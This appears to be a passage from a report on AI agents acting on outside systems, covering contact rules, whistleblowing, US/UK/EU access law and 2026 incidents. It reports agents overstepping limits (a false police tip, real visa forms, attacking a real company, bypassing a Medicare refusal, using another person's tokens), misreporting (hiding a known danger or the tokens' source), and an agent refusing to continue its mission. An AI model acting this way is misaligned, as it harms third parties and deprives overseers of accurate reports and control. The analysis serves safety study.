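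An agent may also notice a danger and leave it out of its report. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact about the user made a later action harmful, such as booking an MRI scan for someone with a pacemaker. In 81–87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model at its default setting, the agent wrote down the conflict, confirmed the action anyway and reported success without telling the user. A patient who read only that report would have no reason to question the booking. The two tested agents built specifically to operate computers almost never wrote down the conflict, so a user could rarely have found it even in their working notes.

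## Limits on whom the agent may contact

Nobody can take back an agent's message once the recipient has read it, whereas a patient can cancel a wrongly booked scan. A message can also embarrass the user or commit them to something, as when Muse accepted an offer for Robb's keyboard. And it takes time and attention from a recipient who never agreed to deal with an agent.

Suppose a conference organiser has an agent ask 40 hotels for a price, and each hotel spends 15 minutes preparing a quote. The agent might save the organiser two hours of writing, but the hotels spend ten hours in total, and 39 of them get no booking. A person writing each request by hand would probably have stopped after five or six. If such requests become common, hotels may start to ignore them, including those from people who are ready to book.

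An agent contacts people when it emails them, but also when it posts a comment, books a table, proposes a change to someone's code or fills in a form on a website.

### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Nobody had asked the model to send a tip. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so the model chose both the task and how to carry it out.

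The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about a murder, the model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page. It then asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

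Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the page had not described any suspect, so there was no description for anyone to match. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model left the name and contact fields empty. The police therefore could not have replied. The ban on entering personal data may explain the empty fields. If so, a rule meant as a safeguard also made the false tip anonymous.

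The website's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have reviewed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Officials have not explained why the filter marked it as spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch another false tip, especially one with a name and telephone number. A tip that got through could waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect someone who happened to be on that street.

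Anthropic judged that this and the other incidents it disclosed had "minimal real-world impact". A few hours before Anthropic published its report, the police said in a statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic was describing what had happened, while the police were also concerned about the effects such a tip could have.

The instructions listed forbidden actions and had a gap typical of such lists. They prohibited "anything destructive" but left the model to decide what counted as destructive. Whoever wrote that phrase may have been thinking of deleted data, which would not cover an invented witness statement. A rule against submitting any form would have covered the tip, but then the test could not have shown whether the model could complete a form-based task.

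### Forms sent by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes one case, in which an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same evaluation, the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Southern also reports that Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times although it had been told to stop before submitting.

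The State Department said it had received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, one in May and 19 in August. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the applications were incomplete, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the department had not processed any of them when the incident came to light. The department also said the model had not compromised any department systems, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*. Anthropic's report did not name the agencies, so it is hard to match the visa applications to a particular test.

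The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), described the agents as "acting on their own". That describes the submissions fairly, but Anthropic had set up the tests and connected the models to the live web.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. This explanation fits the practice form, where the model found another way to finish after meeting an obstacle. It fits the police tip less well, because nothing was stopping the model from finishing, and it had invented a task that it should not have performed. An instruction to stop and report when the practice copy fails might therefore prevent the first mistake but not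 the second.

Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the tip and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects these actions. This is a strong access control, but tests without the live web may show less about how agents behave on it, and cutting off access doesn't help people whose agents need the web to do their work.

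### Rules for contact and what they cost

The conference organiser could set several kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only drafts messages | Messages that no person has read | Somebody has to check and send each one |
| It writes only to approved recipients | Unwanted contact with strangers, and leaks to outside addresses | It can't approach anyone new |
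| It sends a limited number of messages | Mass mailings and repeated reminders | Large tasks take longer |
| Each message states that an AI wrote it | Recipients mistaking the agent for a person | Some recipients may not answer |
| Replies go to an address that a person reads | Complaints and questions that nobody sees | The organiser gets some of the mail they hoped to avoid |
| The agent invents no facts or identities | False statements in the organiser's name | The agent fails at tasks it could have completed by lying |

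Drafting gives the most protection for a single unusual message. At a minute each, checking 40 nearly identical messages would take 40 minutes, and the organiser might well stop reading after the first ten. Approving one text and letting a program insert the hotels' names would be quicker.

A list of approved recipients works well here because the organiser can choose the hotels beforehand. It would not suit an agent whose job is to find new suppliers. A looser version lets the agent reply to anyone who has written to it first, including scammers.

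The list also has to cover websites. If the Philadelphia test had limited only the addresses the model could email, the tip would still have gone through. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. A program outside the model could block POST requests except to approved sites. This would stop most form submissions, but it would also break some harmless search boxes and login pages that use POST. The block would also miss changes made through GET requests, which a few badly designed sites allow.

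A limit on the number of messages protects the hotels as well as the organiser. If the agent asks eight hotels first and contacts the other 32 only if none is suitable, the hotels may spend a total of two hours on quotes instead of ten. If it has the wrong date, eight hotels receive the error instead of 40. The limit should apply to each recipient as well as to the total, since 40 reminders to one hotel would be worse than one message to each of 40. But no reasonable limit would have prevented the police tip, which was a single message.

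Stating that an AI is writing lets recipients decide how much weight to give a message. A police officer who read "An AI agent submitted this" would know at once that there was no eyewitness. The agent's operator can have a program add the statement, so that it doesn't depend on the model. It belongs in each message, because a recipient may never look at the sender's profile. But the statement wouldn't have saved the buyer who went to Robb's house a wasted trip, because the message would still have been false.

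That buyer's messages also show why it is useful to have a reply address that a person reads. He wrote several times to an account that nobody was watching, and the agent gave him false answers. An assistant with its own email address, such as Instinct, keeps the user's inbox private, but a complaint sent there may reach only the system that caused the problem. The organiser could give a second address that a person checks.

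The rule against invented facts and identities is the hardest to enforce from outside, because a program can't easily tell which sentences are true. In AISI's test of July 2026, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When several apparent strangers ask for the same change, they look like independent supporters. A program can check the sender's account and confirm that a date or price comes from the organiser's records. Those checks would probably have missed Muse's "Yep I'm here!", because the message contained nothing to look up.

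Models may also send messages that their task does not call for. Instinct did this in ordinary use when it sent an unrequested email from Stanton's account. Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission in Anthropic's own tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Giving the agent no means of sending messages is therefore a stronger safeguard than telling it not to write to people. Most users could sensibly let the agent send routine messages to approved recipients, up to a limit, but only draft messages to strangers.

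### Legal duties to disclose an AI

The law requires disclosure in some of these situations. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It is not required where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or for some systems that the law authorizes for detecting and investigating crime.

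This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under this rule, a private person selling a keyboard in France would not have to tell buyers about the agent, but the agent's provider would have to build in a way for buyers to find out. That is harder when the agent writes from its user's email account, because the recipient sees only the user's name unless the product adds a notice to the message.

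California's law on bots, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the bot's user also aims to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that it is a bot is not liable under the law.

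The California law defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the activity is not the result of a person. An agent that sometimes writes from its user's personal account may not meet that definition. A false police tip would also fall outside this law, since it promotes neither a sale nor a vote, although other laws could apply. Because these rules don't cover many messages, it makes sense to include a one-line disclosure of the agent even where no law requires it.

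### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

Rules on contact normally protect outsiders from unwanted messages. But if an agent finds evidence of a serious crime in its principal's files, an outsider may badly need to know about it, and the principal may have a bad reason for blocking the message.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 brought this problem to wide attention in May 2025. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the relevant passage. The testers placed Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave it a command line from which it could run programs, and added an instruction such as "take initiative". The model would then "frequently take very bold action", such as locking users out of systems it could reach or sending bulk emails to the media and the police. Earlier models had done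 this too, but less readily.

In a post, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the example of a user faking data in a pharmaceutical trial. He later deleted the post because people were taking it out of context. Bowman said that reporting a user was not possible in normal use and happened only when testers gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. The test therefore does not show how often an ordinary agent would report its user. But such access is less unusual in 2026, when many people let agents run commands and read their email, and anyone can write "take initiative" in a prompt.

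O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, though O'Reilly knew of no case outside tests. The paper suggests conflicting instructions as a cause. A model told not to assist illegal activity and to respect its user's privacy has no clear way to follow both rules when it finds evidence of a crime.

An agent can also report a crime that did not happen. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes Claudius, a Claude-based agent that ran a simulated vending business. After ten days without sales, Claudius decided to close the business, then noticed that its account was still paying a $2 fee. It drafted an urgent email to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", but the email was never sent. When the administrators told it to continue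 its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement. Claudius had apparently mistaken an ordinary charge for theft, perhaps because it assumed that its decision to close the business had ended the fee.

The argument for letting agents report suspected wrongdoing is that they could prevent harm. An agent that processes a company's trial data may see falsified results before any honest employee does. If a dangerous drug reaches patients because the agent stayed silent, the harm falls on people who had no say in the agent's instructions. Human employees in the same position often stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs, a risk the agent does not face. Investigators could still check each report before acting on it, as they do with reports from people.

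The usefulness of those reports would depend heavily on how often agents report innocent tasks. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, 100 of which involve serious wrongdoing, and they report 80 of those 100. If they also wrongly report one innocent task in 1,000, they will make about 1,000 false accusations, and only about 7% of their reports will be right. For half the reports to be right, agents could wrongly report only about one innocent task in 12,500. These numbers are invented, but real wrongdoing is probably rare enough in ordinary work to cause the same problem.

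Agents are also likely to make such mistakes because they see only part of the situation. A folder of altered trial results might be evidence of fraud, or it might be a training exercise or a set of errors that the company has already disclosed to the regulator. An employee could ask a colleague which it was. Anthropic itself warned that the model could make mistakes when users give it incomplete or misleading information. Somebody could exploit this by planting false documents where a rival's agent will read them, so that the agent makes the accusation.

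A mistaken report also discloses private information, and the disclosure can't be undone. The attached files could include patients' records or legal advice. Lawyers and doctors in particular would have good reason not to use an agent if they believed it might send their files to the police. The tip in Philadelphia had no return address, and even when a report has one, the recipient can't question an agent as it would a witness, who may face consequences for lying.

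O'Reilly's article raises the separate concern that governments may demand the behaviour once they know it is possible. Its author recalls an internship at Bell Labs in 1977, when a colleague worked out how to count the money that callers lost in pay phones on failed calls. The manager told everyone never to mention it, because regulators might require the telephone companies to calculate the sum and pay it to the states. Similarly, lawmakers might require agents to report suspected crimes, and developers would then find it hard to train the behaviour out. Whether that would be bad depends on how accurate the reports were.

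At present the case against unsupervised reporting is stronger. The known examples are staged tests and mistaken accusations, and nobody has shown that agents can keep false reports rare enough. Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, but that Claude should rule out doing so without authorization for now, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough.

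An agent that may not write to outsiders can still refuse to continue, explain why, and leave the evidence in its log. In the agent's mandate, the company can also name someone to whom it may report suspected wrongdoing, such as a compliance officer or a member of the audit committee. That person can investigate what the agent couldn't see and decide whether to go to the authorities. This works poorly if the owner is faking the data and also reads the reports. The agent can then only refuse to help, and the owner may carry on without it.

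## Whose permission an agent needs on someone else's system

Even an agent that writes to nobody usually works on other people's computers. Someone who tells an agent to reorder toilet paper can let it use their shopping account, but the shop owns the website and may not want agents on it. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) discusses whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime in that situation. The person who sends the agent faces the broader question of whose agreement it needs before it acts.

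### Four kinds of access

The answer depends on the user's own position on the system:

- *A public page*, such as a hotel's list of room rates. The owner published it for anyone to read, so an agent can normally read it too, unless the owner has objected.
- *The user's own account on someone else's service*. The user decides who may act for them, while the owner decides how customers may use the service. They may disagree about agents.
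- *A shared account*. A customer who shares a phone account with a sister can let an agent read the customer's own bills, but only the sister can agree to let it read her call records.
- *A system where the user has no standing*, such as another company's server or a stranger's account. The user has no permission to pass on, so only the owner, or someone the owner has put in charge, can authorize the agent.

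During a task, an agent can move from one kind of access to another on the same website. Bird's agent started with his own gym membership and ended up changing a stranger's reservation on the same server.

### What US law treats as unauthorized access

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It forbids people from obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they are allowed. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and an owner can sue if losses reach $5,000 within a year.

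The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that his department let him use only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that database, whatever his reason. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

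*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a data-analysis company, hiQ Labs, that collected information from LinkedIn profiles anyone could see without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that this was probably not access "without authorization". But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

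Companies that collect public data can face other claims. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's lawsuit against Oxylabs, an alleged data scraper. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes.

Accounts behind a password are different. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook's users had shared their passwords with a company that gathered their social media accounts in one place. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had agreed to it. Once Facebook sent a letter telling the company to stop, any further access was unauthorized.

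### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon's terms prohibit robots, and Perplexity had reportedly agreed about a year earlier to stop using its agents on Amazon but later resumed. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also alleges Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

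In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, the customer's permission was not enough when Amazon had refused access.

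The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and an agent is a tool.
2. Under *Van Buren*, accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it.
3. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the browser there requests Amazon's pages. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly.
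4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even when it works through a user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). The judges disagreed, and they also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour.

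The ruling decided who accessed Amazon's site, but it did not find that Amazon had to let the agent in. A footnote quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims that the court did not rule out, including interference with property and bypassing technical protections. If the user is the one who accesses the site, an owner may decide to pursue users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, public backlash may be all that stops a company like Amazon from doing so.

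On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The judge decided only that Amazon may argue those claims, and nobody has won the case yet.

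How an agent runs could matter a great deal to the legal result. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), each user's Muse works from a cloud computer that Meta provides, rather than from the shopper's own machine. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a company could control its agent in a way that means the company itself enters the site. A shopper might give the same instruction to an agent on their own machine and to one in the cloud, and see no difference between them.

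### The case for letting users choose their software

People already use software that website owners did not choose, such as password managers and screen readers for the blind. Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Customer Experience Dive quotes Perplexity's broader claim that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Perplexity argues that if customers may pay a human assistant to buy toilet paper, they should also be allowed to use an agent.

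Supporters also distrust owners' motives. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent doesn't look at advertisements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who offer helpful tools. The Ninth Circuit showed some sympathy, saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

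Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. It argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon also said it had to build new systems to detect Comet's traffic. A shop can't see what a customer has authorized an agent to do, and it may have to handle the complaint and the return if the agent makes a mistake.

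The two sides disagree mainly about whether the agent is part of the customer's equipment or a separate visitor from another company. For an ordinary purchase, the customer's argument seems stronger, since the agent does only what the customer could do by hand. The argument is weaker when the agent does something no customer could do, such as checking 10,000 prices an hour, or when its provider copies the account data for its own use. Amazon's advertising income gives it a reason to exclude even a safe agent, but its security concerns may still be valid.

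Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, sees problems with either rule. If the law enforces every owner's wishes, people could face serious liability for visiting a site without researching its conditions. But owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, and they will probably claim more power than they need.

### The position in the UK and the EU

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Authority has to come from someone entitled to control that kind of access. A customer does not control access to a shop's servers, so a court would probably look for the shop's consent. A customer who did not know of a ban on agents would lack the knowledge the offence requires, but one who had read a notice like Amazon's and sent the agent back would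 be in a weaker position.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize intentionally accessing a system "without right" by getting past a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble says that a breach of terms of service alone should not lead to criminal liability. The directive therefore gives little support for prosecuting a shopper whose agent merely ignored a website's terms, though national laws can differ and the website's owner may have a claim for breach of contract.

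For bank accounts, EU law mostly favours the user. Under the payment services directive of 2015, customers may use a licensed outside service to view their online accounts or start payments, even if the bank has no contract with that service. The service must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects, and the bank may refuse it only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. A similar rule for shopping agents would protect the customer's choice of software and let the shop identify the agent. It would also require somebody to license the agents, which would be hard on small developers and people who run open-source agents at home.

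### How a website can state its wishes

A website owner has several ways to tell agents what they may do, but most work only if the agent or its user cooperates.

| Method | What it communicates | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The conditions for using the service | Nothing automatically, but the owner can close an account or sue a user who accepted them |
| robots.txt | Which automated visitors may fetch which pages | Nothing |
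| Login wall | That only account holders may enter | It keeps out visitors without a credential, but not an agent that has a customer's |
| Signed agent identity | Which organisation operates the agent | Nothing alone, but the site can block or limit an agent it has identified |

*robots.txt* is a text file that lists rules for automated visitors by name. Each visitor's name comes from its *user agent string*, a label that software sends when it requests a page. The internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that these rules are not a form of access authorization. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon disallowed 99 named agents in its file in September 2026 but could not name Muse, because Meta had published no label for it. A program can also easily send a false label.

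Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, makes the label much harder to fake. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. The website can then let one operator's agents in, limit how many pages they request, or contact the operator about a problem.

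A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent has its user's permission or that it will behave well. Signatures also can't stop other agents from visiting unsigned. A website could refuse all unsigned automated visitors, but it would first have to recognise them, and an agent using a normal browser looks much like a person. Amazon distinguished Muse from ordinary shoppers but has not explained how.

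### Agents that pose as human visitors

The best argument for hiding an agent's identity is that owners may block agents that disclose it. If Amazon blocks all such agents, a developer who wants customers to have a choice has a reason to hide what its agent is. Techdirt also notes that browsers and privacy tools routinely leave out identifying labels. Many people would rather not tell every website what software they use.

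Leaving out a label is different from giving a false one, or from ticking a box that says "I am not a robot". A false answer takes away a decision that may rightly be the owner's. It also makes mistakes harder to trace. If an agent orders the same item 40 times, the shop's records will show that the customer placed the orders, and the shop may suspend that customer for fraud. Owners who can't tell agents from people may add puzzles and identity checks for everyone, which would be especially hard on people who use screen readers.

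Disguising an agent can also count against whoever arranged it. A company that disguises its agent after the system's owner has told it to stay away will find it hard to argue that it thought it had permission. The agent's user may not know about the disguise, even though their account is at risk.

An agent should therefore identify itself when it acts in an account or changes anything, and should never claim to be human. Some owners will use this disclosure to exclude agents for purely commercial reasons. That harms customers, but competition law or a right of access like the one for bank accounts would be a better remedy than disguising the agent.

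### Three common excuses

People, and agents explaining their own actions, tend to defend unauthorized access in one of three ways.

Justifying access by saying a system "was publicly reachable" assumes that the server accepted the request and that the owner therefore agreed to it. The first assumption is usually true. The second is reasonable for a page that the owner published for visitors to read, which is roughly what the court decided in *hiQ*. It fails when the server accepts the request because of a mistake, as the gym's server did.

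The law is less settled than the ethics here. In 2010, two men collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners by sending guessed SIM card numbers to an AT&T server that required no password. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether the access was unauthorized.

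An agent still needs permission to use something that nobody seems to be using. It can seldom confirm that the thing is really unused. A gym place three months ahead looks free, but the gym is holding it for members who will book when the window opens. Using the thing often costs someone money, too. If a company pays $3 an hour for a rented server only while it is running, an agent that runs it for a 48-hour weekend adds $144 to the bill. Even when the thing is unused and using it would cost nothing, the owner is entitled to decide who uses it. Strangers may not sleep in an empty holiday home without permission, even if they leave it clean.

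Anyone who excuses an agent's access by saying "it did no harm" assumes that the agent knows all the effects of its action, and that access is wrong only if it causes harm. An agent sees what the server returns, which may not include a crashed program or an employee's alarm at an unknown login. The owner may also have to investigate before anyone can say that nothing happened. If two engineers each spend four eight-hour days checking the system at $100 an hour, the investigation costs $6,400. The CFAA counts such costs, if reasonable, towards the $5,000 in losses an owner needs to sue.

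Lack of harm can justify a lighter penalty, but it does not create permission, which has to come before the action, when nobody yet knows whether it will be harmless. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under the Computer Misuse Act. He had donated to a tsunami appeal, worried that the website was a fake, and tested it by typing an address meant to reach folders outside the public page. He did no damage, but the court fined him £400. Many security researchers thought the conviction harsh.

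### A check before the agent acts

Nobody could read the terms of every page an agent opens, and for ordinary reading of public pages there is little need to. The check is worth making before an agent logs in, changes something or collects a large amount of data:

1. *Whose system is it, and whose account or data will the action affect?* If another person shares the account, get their agreement to anything that affects them.
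2. *Could the user properly do this by hand?* If not, the agent can't do it for them.
3. *Has the owner refused?* Look at the terms of use, robots.txt and any notice or error message. A refusal means that the agent should stop, even if another route is open.
4. *Did the owner provide this route for this purpose?* A documented booking button passes, while a missing permission check does not.
5. *Will the agent say truthfully what it is if the website asks?* If the task depends on a false answer, choose another way to do it.

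If any answer is unclear, the agent should leave the system as it is and report to its user, who can ask the owner or do the task in person.

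## How agents overstep on other people's systems, and what reduces it

In the main incidents of 2026, agents acted on other people's systems when they should have stopped and reported. Nearly all of these agents were working for AI companies, in training or in tests, and usually without the safeguards of public products. The incidents show what agents may do in those conditions, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would do the same.

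### Treating a reachable system as a permitted one

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

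In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target, which belonged to a fictional company, without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to that company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model noted that the website and its users were real but carried on, reasoning that the site must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Three other runs attacked the same company. An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in an exercise from the same evaluator, Irregular, so the error is not limited to Claude.

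Anthropic later paused copies of the transcript at various points and asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization. It said yes 75% of the time. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that it had no such permission. Opus 4.7 could evidently answer correctly with these more specific questions, but when Anthropic re-ran key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the runs.

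The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task also mistook another organisation's machine for part of the exercise. After accidentally making its own target unreachable and trying eight times to give up, it broke into that machine and read one person's personal information.

### Working around a refusal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent then turned to a statistics service run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the service refused it some information, the agent found a way around the refusal.

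The agent obtained public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", but Albanese called the situation unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will also examine why the government's systems did not detect the breach.

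Bird's gym had at least accepted the request that removed another member, whereas the Medicare service had refused the agent's request. A refusal is usually the clearest sign an agent gets of what a system's owner wants. But a model receives it as text reporting that a request failed, just as it would for a broken link or a mistyped address, so an agent that has learned to get past errors may try to get past a refusal too.

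An agent can overstep even when the information it collects is public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used other people's access keys to collect public FBI crime figures. One key was on an obscure code-sharing page. The researchers who traced the activity said that the agents had only circumvented restrictions on bots, not hacked a private database, and that almost anyone could get such a key. That makes the agents' choice harder to excuse, since they could have asked for their own key. The owner of a borrowed key may also get blamed for what the borrower does with it.

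### Deciding that the owner would not mind

On 26 June, an internal OpenAI research model was doing a training task on Sepolia, a network where developers test software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency. The model needed Sepolia tokens, which have no monetary value, but could not get any from the services that give them away. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, which quotes OpenAI's report, says that the model found another person's account with enough tokens. It considered whether using them would be ethical, concluded that they were "effectively abandoned", and used them. The model's final report did not mention where the tokens had come from.

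OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted "its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". The model may have been right that the harm was small, but another developer might have been keeping the tokens for a test, especially if free ones were hard to get. The omission from the report made matters worse because its readers would not have known there was an owner to repay. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later.

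### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic is most concerned about an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. In another capture-the-flag exercise with an open connection, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter that company's live database.

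Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When the security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It had also looked for ways to pay for a phone number to open an account. Anthropic thinks that a human participant who had to take such steps would probably have realised that it was no longer just an exercise.

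An internal Anthropic research model also concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, after its target shut down automatically partway through the task. It broke into one outside system, mistaking the system for a target meant for other competitors. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

### How many incidents the companies have found

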